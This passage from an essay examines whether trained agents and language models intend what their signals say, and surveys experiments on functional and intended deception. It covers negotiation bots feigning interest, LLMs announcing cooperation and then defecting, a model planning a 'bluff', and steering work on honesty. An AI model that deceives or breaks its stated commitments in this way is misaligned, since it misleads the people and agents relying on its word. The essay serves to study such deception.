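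Cheng and colleagues ran a related experiment with people. Participants were asked to move a character on a map to one of two equally attractive restaurants in as few steps as possible. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed the character off course and made the other restaurant the better choice. Participants tended to keep heading for their original destination, unlike a model that recalculated the best route from its current position. Participants also avoided paths that kept both options open. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that people form commitments even when doing so worsens their performance.

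But persistence alone doesn't establish commitment. *Building momentum* explains people's excessive persistence with a model in which they carry over estimates of a goal's value from earlier moments. When a goal's prospects change gradually, this shortcut performs almost as well as the best strategy.

A network with memory could produce the same pattern as the committed sender. Suppose its estimate of the bonus starts at 0 and moves a quarter of the way towards the true value each time it sees the payoffs. After seeing a bonus of 1 once, its estimate is 0.25, so it cooperates. With a bonus of 10, its estimate is 2.5, so it defects. Showing the payoffs twice before the sender moves would help distinguish the two. With a bonus of 1, the second showing raises the network's estimate to 0.44 and it defects, but a committed sender should not change its choice just because it sees the same payoffs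 again.

The researcher would also have to connect the commitment with the symbol. One way is to find an internal state that usually precedes symbol 7 and copy it into a round where the sender would otherwise have sent symbol 3 and defected. If the sender then sends 7, cooperates, and keeps cooperating when a small bonus appears, the state seems to produce both the symbol and the commitment.

### Messages generated from a plan

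Designers can also give agents a planning mechanism and train them to send messages about their plans. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared such agents with agents that had to develop messages without this mechanism. Two agents on a grid had to occupy two different goal squares within 200 steps. In the main comparison, each could see only objects within two squares. They shared a reward of 1 for success, with small penalties for taking time and for both stopping on the same goal.

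In the first design, each agent's network produced a move and a message of a single bit, and training alone determined how the agents used it. The second design, called Intention Communication, generated messages like this:

1. The network combines what the agent observes with its partner's last message in an internal state.
2. The agent's policy draws a possible next move from this state, and another network estimates the state that would follow.
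3. The program repeats this until it has simulated three steps.
4. A further network compresses the simulated states into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

Hill and colleagues report these success rates:

| Grid | No messages | One-bit messages | Messages from simulated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The difference is very large, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to planning. The second design's messages could carry 24 bits instead of one, and its networks were more elaborate. Giving the first design a larger vocabulary did not help. It exceeded 1% success only when each message was a single symbol with two or three possible values, which suggests those agents had trouble learning to use larger messages. A fairer comparison would use the same message network in both designs, so that they differed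 only in whether they had the simulated plan.

Hill and colleagues checked whether the one-bit messages mattered. On a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything, replacing every message with 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%. They report no such test for the messages from simulated plans, and they don't say how much the results varied between training runs.

The simulated plan also doesn't determine the sender's next move, which the program chooses separately, using the same policy but another random draw. If the policy gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first move in the plan will differ from the real one 48% of the time. The training description includes no separate penalty for inaccurate predictions, so the simulated states need not match where the agent actually goes.

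### Does a built-in plan count as an intention?

A plan can still count as an intention when a designer built the mechanism that produces it, since people didn't design their own capacity to plan either. In this experiment, the designers decided that the agents would simulate their next steps, but not which goal each agent would head for. On Bratman's account, whether the plan is an intention depends on whether it guides the agent and persists.

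By that standard, the plans in Intention Communication are closer to forecasts. The program makes a new plan at every step, and the old plan does not constrain the new one. A modified agent could carry out the first move of its plan and keep the rest until it had a good reason to drop it. If its messages came from that plan, there would be more reason to say that they express an intention.

S# is already closer to this, since it follows an expert for several rounds and takes both its moves and its messages from that expert. It would be an even better example if it could reconsider early when circumstances changed enough.

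Dennett's account could support attributing intentions to both systems. If "this agent is heading for the upper goal" predicts an agent's moves across many grids, it doesn't matter whether the program stores that plan or recalculates it at each step. But the attribution has to predict what the agent does, not just which messages it sends.

### Are these only dispositions?

A sceptic might say that agents trained by reward have only dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water but does not intend to. On this view, training has made the agent more likely to send symbol 7 and cooperate after certain observations, and calling this an intention adds nothing.

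On Bratman's account, this is right for the small network without memory. But that doesn't rule out intentions in other trained networks. The woman who intends to go to the beach is also disposed to turn down a Saturday meeting, look up the trains and reconsider if a storm is coming. Bratman's account explains these dispositions together by a lasting state that settles what she will do. A network could have acquired a state with the same role through training, just as people acquire many of their planning habits through experience.

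Researchers can investigate whether a particular network has such a state. The sceptic could still insist that it would be only a more complicated disposition, but would then need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people. Dennett would say that once the attribution predicts behaviour well, there is no further fact to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is harder to dismiss, because the answer may depend on how the researcher models the agent and its goals. The researcher should at least say which model the claim depends on.

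Emergent communication research still offers little evidence that senders have intentions to express. Wolff and colleagues came close with probes that predicted where agents would be heading five steps later, but an agent that reacts to the nearest target at every step can be just as predictable. To show that a symbol expresses an intention, a researcher would need to find a state that keeps guiding the sender after the situation that produced it has changed.

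## Ask whether the sender means anything by the symbol

A sender can reveal a plan without trying to tell anyone about it, as people do when they glance at the door before they leave. Symbol 7 could likewise reveal that its sender is about to cooperate. The strongest claim about the symbol is that the sender uses it to tell its partner something. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what it takes to tell someone something.

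### Grice's analysis

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compares two ways a policeman can stop a car, by standing in its way or by waving. A driver will brake for a man in the road whether or not she thinks he wants her to. The wave works only because she realises that he wants her to stop, so on Grice's account only the wave means "stop".

On this account, someone means something by an action if they intend three things:

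1. The action will have some effect on another person, such as a belief or a response.
2. The other person will recognise that intention.
3. This recognition will help to produce the effect.

Grice reaches the last two conditions by considering cases that lack them. In one, someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The plan works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention behind it, so leaving the handkerchief there doesn't mean anything. In another, someone shows a husband a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will affect him only if he thinks it is meant to inform him and isn't just a doodle. Grice concludes that the person who makes the drawing means something by it, while the person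 who shows the photograph does not.

Grice also rejects a simpler theory that he finds in the work of C. L. Stevenson. Roughly, it says that a sign means something if the speaker's attitude tends to produce the sign, the sign tends to produce an attitude in the audience, and both tendencies come from conditioning. Speaker consistency and causal influence measure something very similar to these two tendencies for symbol 7. Grice objects that many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and many who see them do it conclude that they are going to one. Both tendencies are learned, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance". If Grice is right, high scores on both measures don't show that the sender means anything by symbol 7.

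### What the sender would need

Suppose a sender uses symbol 7 to mean, in Grice's sense, that it will cooperate. On one influential reading, by Dan Sperber, it intends the receiver to believe that it intends the receiver to believe that it will cooperate. To do this, it would need:

- a goal for how the receiver will respond, which the tests for intention could detect
- a model of the receiver as something that has beliefs, which a symbol can change
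- a way to represent the receiver as recognising the sender's own goal
- an expectation that this recognition will give the receiver a reason to respond as intended.

The last item also requires that recognising what the sender wants gives the receiver a reason to respond. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a request to blush. Grice thinks the grunt has no meaning, because recognising the request causes the blush without giving the man a reason for it. A small receiver network that simply becomes more likely to cooperate when it receives symbol 7 seems closer to this man than to the driver.

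Critics argue that these demands are too high even for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice replied that he was giving a rational explanation of communication, not describing the mental steps behind it. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez defend him by distinguishing what a system computes from how it computes it. For example, two programs can both calculate 2*x*², one by squaring *x* and doubling the result, the other by doubling *x* and multiplying by *x*.

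This defence also applies to neural agents. A researcher need not find a separate part of the network for each of Grice's intentions, but the network would still have to behave as a sender with those intentions would, including when the receiver cannot recognise what the sender is trying to do.

### Meaning without communicative intentions

Skyrms's and Millikan's theories allow a symbol to mean something even if its sender means nothing by it. Grice resists this separation, because he takes "the symbol meant something" to be roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by it". He admits that traffic lights are a difficult case, because a red light means that traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody meant this when the light changed. He still sees some reference to a person's intentions there. The threats that S# sends could similarly get their meaning from the people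 who wrote them, but a symbol that agents develop in training has no such author.

Millikan argues that even ordinary speech doesn't usually depend on the intentions Grice described. If someone hears the doorbell and tells a friend "There's someone at the door", the friend will normally believe it without thinking about the speaker's mind. The sentence works because sentences like it have informed hearers in the past. Millikan accepts that hearers sometimes have to consider a speaker's intentions, for example when the speaker uses words in a completely new way.

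David Lewis's signalling game does not require the players to think about each other, as the urns show. But his account of convention relies on common knowledge, which requires people to be able to infer what others know. Skyrms's version of the game is therefore a clearer alternative to Grice than Lewis's account of human conventions.

Robert Brandom and, more recently, Geurts explain communication through commitments instead of mental states. When Barney promises Betty that he will do the dishes, she is entitled to rely on this, whatever he was thinking. Likewise, a poker player who says "check" has checked even if he intended to bet. The sequences in *AI Mother Tongue* resemble the poker example, since [10, 15] counts as cooperating whatever state the sender is in. But Liu's agents, unlike poker players, don't hold each other to the rules. A partner that retaliates only when the sender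 defects after symbol 7 comes closer to doing so. Brandom would probably still ask whether the sender has broken a commitment or only received a lower reward, because he does not think norms reduce to natural facts.

### Positions in between

In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, Moore keeps Grice's first two conditions but argues that they require much less than Sperber thinks. He imagines early humans searching for tubers before language existed. One finds a promising patch, but another is carrying the digging tool. The first catches the other's eye and then points at the ground.

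A sender can point to show what response she wants, and catch the receiver's eye to make it clear that the gesture is for him. Moore calls the pointing the sign and the eye contact the act of address. To produce them, she has to understand that others have goals, keep track of what they have seen, and realise that her gesture will fail unless he notices it, but she does not need to know that beliefs can be false.

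Moore suggests that how a communicator deals with failure could show this understanding. If the other person didn't see the gesture, she should try harder to get his attention. If he saw it but misunderstood, she should try a different gesture.

Most experiments with neural agents cannot test whether the sender means anything by a symbol, because the program delivers every message and the sender never has to attract the receiver's attention. A researcher could let the receiver watch only one of several channels at a time and give the sender a sound that attracts it. After a failure, a sender that means something by its symbol should repeat the sound if the receiver was watching another channel, and change the symbol if the receiver saw it but responded wrongly. Ordinary reward could train these as two separate habits, so the best evidence would be how the sender responds to kinds of failure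 that never occurred in training.

Bar-On (2021), in *How to do things with nonwords*, suspects that even Moore's version is too demanding for the creatures whose communication developed into language. She looks for communication that depends on responding to another's state of mind but does not require a concept of one. Her examples include wild chimpanzees in Uganda, whose alarm calls about a snake depend on whether the others have already seen it or heard a call. She also uses Millikan's example of a dog that can recognise that a squirrel is about to escape up a tree without understanding what an intention is. Her earlier *Origins of Meaning* (2013) describes animals as showing their states of mind without intentionally telling anyone about them.

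Włodarczyk (2021), in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, objects that accounts like Bar-On's focus on what communicative behaviour is for and neglect the mechanisms behind it. Researchers who study neural agents are better placed, because they can look for the mechanisms directly.

The table applies these accounts to a small network that has learned to send symbol 7 in an ordinary game.

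| Account | What it requires | Verdict on symbol 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | The sender wants its intention to be recognised and to have its effect partly for that reason | No evidence that the sender means anything |
| Moore | The sender has a goal for the receiver and deliberately addresses a sign to it | No evidence, since the sender never has to get attention |
| Bar-On | The sender or receiver adjusts to the other's state of mind | Possible, if the use of 7 depends on what the partner has noticed |
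| Millikan | The symbol has a function that explains its continued use | The symbol can have meaning |
| Skyrms | The symbol changes probabilities | The symbol has meaning |

A researcher who writes that symbol 7 "means" something should therefore say whether the claim is about the symbol or the sender. Evidence that the symbol has meaning in Skyrms's sense may not show that the sender means anything by it in Grice's sense.

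### Does agreeing on a symbol require a model of the partner?

If agents could not agree on symbols without modelling each other, their agreement would be evidence that they model each other. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues argue for something close to this in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*.

In their game, agent A sees one of two equally likely states. It can say X, say Y or stay silent. Agent B can listen or not, and then guesses the state. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. Speaking and listening each have a cost. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the chance that A says X in state 1 and in state 2, and *q*X and *q*Y for the chance that B guesses state 1 after X and after Y. When A speaks and B listens, each earns on average, before costs,

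(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*q*X − *q*Y).

The first bracket equals the quantity *Q* from the urns. (The paper's formulas for total reward double this product, but perfect communication would then earn 2 in a game that never pays more than 1.)

All four probabilities start between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither bracket can be larger than 0.2, and the product is at most 0.04. B listens 75% of the time at first, so A can gain at most 0.03 by speaking. If the penalty for speaking is larger than that, A learns to stay silent. B learns to stop listening for the same reason. The agents can therefore stop communicating before they agree on what X means.

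Lőrincz and colleagues compared several ways of learning, with 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 rounds each. Agents that gradually adjusted their behaviour succeeded less often as the cost of communicating rose. Other agents used a "one-step" model, in which they estimated their partner's habits and chose the best reply. Agents with a "two-step" model assumed that their partner was using a one-step model and would adapt. Pairs of agents with these models learned to communicate even when the cost was high, and they agreed fastest when one used a one-step model and the other a two-step model.

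But when both agents used two-step models, they agreed only about half the time. Suppose A says X slightly more often in state 1, while B slightly more often guesses state 2 after X. Each keeps to its own code because it expects the other to adapt, so they agree only if their initial habits happen to match. A more elaborate model of a partner can therefore prevent agreement if it wrongly predicts how the partner will behave.

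The experiment is weaker evidence for a "mind model" than the title suggests. Lőrincz and colleagues say that an agent has to model its partner's intentions, which they define as having access to the partner's reward. But the one-step rule they print uses only the partner's estimated habits and the agent's own cost. The gradual learners estimated those habits too, so the difference between the two kinds of agent may come from how quickly they changed their behaviour.

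The one-step rule also makes A speak unless the cost exceeds twice the rate at which B listens. At the start that limit is 1.5, and the costs are always below 1, so A speaks even though B can barely tell X from Y. The rule keeps the agents talking through the period when gradual learners give up.

A partner model is also unnecessary when signals are free. The urn players in Lewis's game reached a signalling system without one. Lőrincz and colleagues mention other exceptions, including a pair in which one agent has stopped learning and so acts as a teacher. Agreement on symbol 7 is therefore no evidence that the sender models its partner. Even a two-step model represents only what the partner tends to do and how it will adapt, which is much less than Grice's analysis requires.

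### Deception as a test case

People attribute intentions most readily to someone who has misled them. But a signal can mislead without the sender trying to deceive anyone, so there are two claims to separate:

- **Functional deception:** the signal misleads the receiver, and the sender profits from this.
- **Intended deception:** the sender produces the signal in order to give the receiver a false belief.

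Skyrms and Shea define deception functionally. The strategic defectors in the eight-strategy model also deceive in this sense, though they follow a fixed rule and have no beliefs about their partners.

Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2009) observed a related change in robots that searched for food and could emit blue light visible to other robots. Selection favoured the robots that fed most successfully. Early generations emitted light at random, but because the robots gathered around the food, the area near it became brighter. Others could use this light to find the food, which increased competition for it. Later generations emitted less light near food, though they never completely stopped giving information away.

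Agents can come to withhold information without intending to deceive. In this case, robots that emitted less light near food faced less competition and left more descendants. A robot could inherit this habit without representing what the others knew. The dimmer light also kept information from the other robots without necessarily giving them a false belief, so even "functional deception" may be too strong.

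Mike Lewis and colleagues (2017) describe a case that looks more deliberate. In *Deal or No Deal?*, agents negotiated in English over how to divide a set of items, without knowing how much the other side valued each one. Some pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as a supposed compromise. Lewis and colleagues call this deceit and say it requires an agent to form hypotheses about the other's beliefs.

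Reward or imitation could explain the behaviour more simply. If asking for a worthless item and then conceding it led to better deals, reward would have made that sequence more common. The agents had also first learned from negotiations between people, who may have used the same tactic. In either case, an agent could make the misleading request at the right moment without considering what the other side would believe.

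Training an agent to mislead others doesn't show that it intends to mislead them. Bernard and colleagues added an adversary to their picture game and trained it to use the sender's message to fool the receiver. This encouraged the sender to communicate information that was harder to fake, such as the object's category. Although the adversary was trained to deceive, it might only have learned which outputs the receiver tended to get wrong.

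### Evidence for intended deception

To support the stronger claim, a researcher would have to show that the sender's choice of symbol depends on what it expects the receiver to believe. The test for intention, which guarantees the receiver's cooperation, can show whether the sender wants that cooperation but not whether it tries to get it by causing a false belief.

A sender is about to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner normally expects cooperation after symbol 7 and cooperates in return, but expects defection after symbol 3 and defects. Sending either symbol reduces the sender's payoff by 0.1, while staying silent does not. The researcher changes the partner's situation and lets the sender observe the change. The table compares two possible senders.

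| What the sender observes | Sender with a fixed habit | Sender that models its partner's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | sends 7 | sends 7 |
| The partner already knows that the sender will defect | sends 7 | stays silent |
| The partner has learned the two symbols the other way round | sends 7 | sends 3 |
| The partner now does best by doing the opposite of what it expects from the sender | sends 7 | sends 3 |

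The second row is like the chimpanzees' snake calls, because the sender must consider what its partner already knows. In the third row, a sender could succeed just by tracking which symbol gets which response. The last row is more demanding if the sender has never seen how such a partner responds, because it must work out that this partner will cooperate only if it expects a defection. The sender is going to defect, so symbol 3 is the honest signal here. A sender that always sent 7 to exploit its partner would get this case wrong.

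The last three situations must not occur in training, or the sender could learn a separate habit for each. The researcher could also look in the sender's network for a state that corresponds to the partner's belief, change that state, and see whether the sender chooses a different symbol. If it does, and the rest of its behaviour matches the right-hand column, intended deception explains the results much better than a habit that happened to be rewarded.

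Moore thinks deception may be one case where a communicator does need a concept of belief, so a sender that passed these tests would have more than his minimal account requires. It might still not mean anything by its symbol in Grice's sense. The man who plants the handkerchief intends to deceive the detective but has to hide that intention. A liar who says "I will cooperate" wants the listener to recognise that he is trying to make her believe it, and hides only that it is false.

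The researcher could look for this difference with a test based on Grice's photograph. The receiver would sometimes see an accidental clue, such as a reading from the sender's network, that predicts the sender's move exactly as well as symbol 7 does. An extra input would indicate whether the receiver was seeing the clue or a symbol the sender had chosen. If the receiver responded in the same way to both, the symbol would be working like the photograph, and recognising the sender's intention would add nothing. If it responded differently, the researcher could then test whether the sender takes this into account, for example by no longer accepting a penalty to send symbol 7 when the receiver will mistake it for an accident.

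## Apply the checks when the symbols are words

A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of human text to predict what comes next. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it can send "I will cooperate" where a small network would send symbol 7. English speakers settled what this sentence means before anyone trained the model. It is a claim about what the speaker will do, so it is false if the speaker defects, and a researcher doesn't need a special experiment to distinguish it from the request "please cooperate".

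This settles what the sentence means but not why the model produced it. A model could write "I will cooperate" because people often write such things in negotiations, and then choose its move on other grounds. It is still unclear whether the sentence expresses a state that also governs the move.

The words' public meaning complicates some of the earlier checks. The associations of a word like "cooperate" may affect a language model's choice, whereas a small network never receives the name of symbol 7. Some of the experiments below therefore use the names A and B, or green and blue, for the moves.

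### Can a language model assert or promise anything?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and a model trained only on text is given the expressions without the intents. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take one person's place. But when the other meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

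Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that most leading systems now process images and sound as well as text. Researchers have also found patterns inside text-only models that correspond to structures in the world.

Williams and Bayne give several reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Developers fine-tune some of them to give true answers, and people use them partly because the answers are often true, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. If someone challenges a chatbot's statement, the chatbot can often defend it or take it back.

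On the other side, many philosophers think that asserting something requires an intention to say it. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand wouldn't be asserting anything. On Grice's analysis, the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to do.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that even if chatbots lack intentions, we could call what they do "quasi-assertion", and it might still work much like human communication. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), suggesting that a more abstract notion of assertion could fit machines. Williams and Bayne are doubtful, because someone would first have to develop that notion and then show that it is better than the existing ones.

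They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", comparing them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. The toddler has only partly developed some of the abilities that assertion requires. Chatbots may likewise have states that resemble beliefs and intentions in some respects. In two models from the LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark found internal directions that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the models' internal values along these directions, the models treated false statements as true, and the reverse. Todd and colleagues found "function vectors", internal states that can start or interrupt a task such as translating into Spanish.

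Neither finding shows that a model intends to cooperate when it says it will. Unlike "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", the truth of "I will cooperate" depends on what the model does next. A function vector is closer to an intention because it guides what the model does. But on Bratman's account, an intention must also settle the choice and persist until the move.

A promise adds an obligation, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that even assertion requires a speaker whom others can sanction. Others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They think some chatbots meet the first two conditions but none meets the third. A partner that retaliates in a repeated game can lower a model's score, but this meets the third condition only if a low score is bad for the model, which the sceptic doubts.

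A model's words might still bind someone else. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its AI system issues. Similarly, a company that lets a model negotiate for it could be bound by the model's promises, even if the model intended nothing. This doesn't apply to the experiments below, where the models don't represent anyone.

### How often models do what they announce

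*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs.

One of their six games was the Diner's Dilemma, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group that splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person who eats it, while a cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. Each of the five diners gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Yet whatever the others order, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one is better off by 3.8, because they get 5 more in enjoyment and pay only 1.2 more once the extra cost is shared.

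In groups that used only one model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game and Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4%. But the GPT agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, earning 2 each, while the Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each.

How often an agent does what it announces also doesn't show how much its partners can learn from the announcements. The table compares five invented senders. Those that vary their move cooperate half the time.

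| What the sender announces | What it does | Announcements kept | Information about its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperation | Always cooperates | 100% | 0 bits |
| Its actual move | Varies | 100% | 1 bit |
| The opposite of its move | Varies | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always cooperation | Varies | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always cooperation | Always defects | 0% | 0 bits |

The GPT agents were close to the last row, and the Llama agents were close to its mirror image. In both groups, the announcements hardly varied, so they gave the other agents almost no information, true or false, about the next move.

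How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, so a single rate can't describe how honest it is. Claude-Opus-4.6 kept every announcement in Weakest Link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

Agents that broke their announcements had often planned to. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks followed the private plan. The agent may have settled on its move before it spoke, but the planning prompt asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have encouraged it to make the two different. The program also showed each agent its plan again before it announced and before it moved, so a tendency to continue text consistently could explain why the moves matched the plans. Shi and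 colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move. A researcher could test the plan's influence by rewriting it just before the final choice and checking whether the move changes.

In mixed groups, one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents. They ordered expensive dishes in every round, but in the first round they mostly announced cheap ones. By the fourth round, they all announced expensive ones. They had corrected their announcements to match their orders, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list to match what the shopper buys, so the announcements worked more like forecasts than commitments.

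Llama agents, by contrast, tended to order cheap dishes when the others announced cheap ones. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Models can thus interpret a sentence the same way but differ in whether they rely on it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows why it matters who made the announcement. Nine models played the same six games once, and each prompt told the model what it had supposedly announced. The models chose a move other than the announced one 56.6% of the time. The study calls this lying, but a model that never chose the announcement could not have used it to express an intention. GPT-5.1 rated the models' written reasoning in 20,428 of these cases. For most models, the reasoning usually showed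 little or no awareness of breaking a promise, although a model might have left such thoughts out of a brief explanation.

### What changes without the messages

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, removed and replaced messages. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with its usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in three other games. Two copies of a model played ten rounds. In some games, each copy wrote one sentence before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had finished writing.

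Messages made the models' moves much steadier. The table shows how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% |

Messages also made cooperation more common. But these figures don't measure how many announcements the agents kept. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round but always defected would still count as perfectly steady.

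To test whether the content of messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues took records of games with messages, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely each model was to switch moves. Averaged over all four games, Qwen was 12.9 percentage points less likely to switch with the partner's real message than with no message. Unrelated text reduced switching by 7.4 points, but the same text presented as the partner's message increased it by 8.2 points. Qwen therefore responded to both the message's content and its apparent sender.

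Falcon responded about equally to the partner's message (a reduction of 4.4 points) and to unrelated text (4.8 points). For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, even though messages had greatly steadied its play over whole games. Earlier messages or Granite's own previous sentences may have had more effect. A change in play after researchers add a communication channel is therefore weak evidence that the agents are telling each other their intentions, even when the messages are in plain English.

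### Does one internal state drive both the message and the move?

Researchers can study this by steering a model, changing its internal numerical values in a chosen direction while it runs. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, a model with 12 billion weights. To find a direction for agreeableness, they compared the model's internal values under two prompts, one describing its personality as 100% agreeable and the other as 0% agreeable.

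The model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, scored in years of prison. Each player got one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got five years and the defector got none. Before moving, the model sent "cooperate" or "defect" to a partner that followed fixed rules. In effect, an "altruistic" partner made whichever move the model announced, and a "selfish" partner always defected.

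Without steering, the model's median rate of mismatches between word and move was 70%. Steering it towards agreeableness reduced the rate to 0% with the altruistic partner and 10% with the selfish one. Steering it towards conscientiousness reduced the rate to 10% and 20%, respectively.

These results may mean that steering made the model more honest, or only that it made the model cooperate more. Suppose a model always announces cooperation but defects in 70% of rounds. If steering makes it cooperate every time, its mismatches fall from 70% to zero even though its messages haven't changed. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how often each combination of word and move occurred.

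The model also gave its reasoning, message and move in a single reply, and the steering affected all of it, so its move could depend on the word it had just written. In one unsteered reply, the model wrote that it would announce cooperation as a "bluff" and then defect. This is closer to a stated intention to deceive than anything a small network can produce. But the model also wrote that a successful bluff would result in one year in prison for itself, when under the rules it would get none, so its explanation isn't a reliable account of the payoffs it faced.

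Other steering studies measured only which move the model chose. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal values into thousands of features. Adding a feature linked to "sacrifice" gave the small model Gemma-2B an average defection probability of 22%, and subtracting it gave 69%. Features for the words "green" and "blue", the names of the two moves, also had large effects. A feature can therefore change the choice by making a word more likely, without representing a plan.

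In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), steering moved the probability of cooperating from 0.376 to as low as 0.005 and as high as 0.953. At the strongest settings, the model could no longer write fluently, but its choice between the two moves was still clear. So being able to control a model's choice doesn't guarantee similar control over what it says.

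Lorè and colleagues came closer to linking words and moves. In Qwen and Falcon, they found a direction that separated the effects of messages about mutual benefit from those of messages that put the sender first. They removed this direction whenever the model chose a move, but not when it wrote a message. In Qwen, removing it at one layer raised the rate of switching in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 6% to 70%, so the moves evidently depended on something in this direction. But the researchers didn't test whether the model's own messages also depended on it, or compare the result with removing a random direction.

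Some evidence suggests that separate states are involved. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), steering a model towards antisocial traits made it more willing to exploit others but no more willing to deceive them. For example, its score for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed the same. By contrast, steering towards honesty in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) raised honest outcomes in agent tasks from 50% to 71.6%, but 13 of 48 runs that had been honest without steering became deceptive. Neither result identifies a state that produces both a promise to cooperate and the cooperation itself.

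A more direct test would generate the message and the move separately:

1. Before the model writes anything, find an internal direction that predicts whether it will cooperate.
2. Steer along this direction only while the model writes its message, and record how the message changes.
3. Restore the original message, steer only while the model chooses its move, and record how the move changes.
4. Show the model the altered message without any steering, and check whether this alone changes its move.
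5. Repeat the steering with random directions of the same size.

If the chosen direction changes both the message and the move and random directions do not, one state probably influences both. If the move changes only in the fourth step, the model is basing its move on its own words. The researcher would still have to test whether the state persists when the payoffs change slightly, as an intention should.

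### Cicero's messages and planned moves

Designers can also build the link themselves. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022) presents the clearest example, Meta's program Cicero. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time, and the rules don't bind them to their promises.

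Cicero produced a message in roughly this way:

1. A planning program used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players would do.
2. It chose orders for Cicero. It also chose orders for the recipient, selecting from those the recipient was likely to accept the ones that most benefited Cicero.
3. A language model received both sets of orders, along with the board and the conversation, and wrote a message.
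4. Other programs filtered out messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

The researchers called these planned orders "intents". To train the language model, they needed to label messages from thousands of human games with intents, but nobody had recorded what those players were planning. The orders that players submitted were a poor substitute, because a player might have lied in a message or changed plans after later ones.

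They therefore trained another model to predict orders from dialogue, using only games in which the dialogue seemed truthful. For each message, this model received the conversation up to that point and predicted what the sender and recipient would do if nobody said anything more. These predictions served as training labels, so the labels were estimates of what an honest player would probably do after writing the message, not records of anyone's intention. During play, however, the intent for Cicero's current turn was a real plan that existed before the message and helped produce it.

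Diplomacy experts judged messages for 126 game situations and found Cicero's consistent with its plan more often than those of a version that wrote without intents. Cicero also played 40 games in an online league, where its average score was more than double that of its 82 human opponents. That score measures how well the whole system played and doesn't tell us how many promises it kept.

Cicero could break a promise that had matched its plan at the time. It replanned as negotiations continued, and telling another player about an order didn't commit it to that order. It also didn't account for how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game. Its plans shaped its messages, but on Bratman's account they lacked the persistence of intentions.

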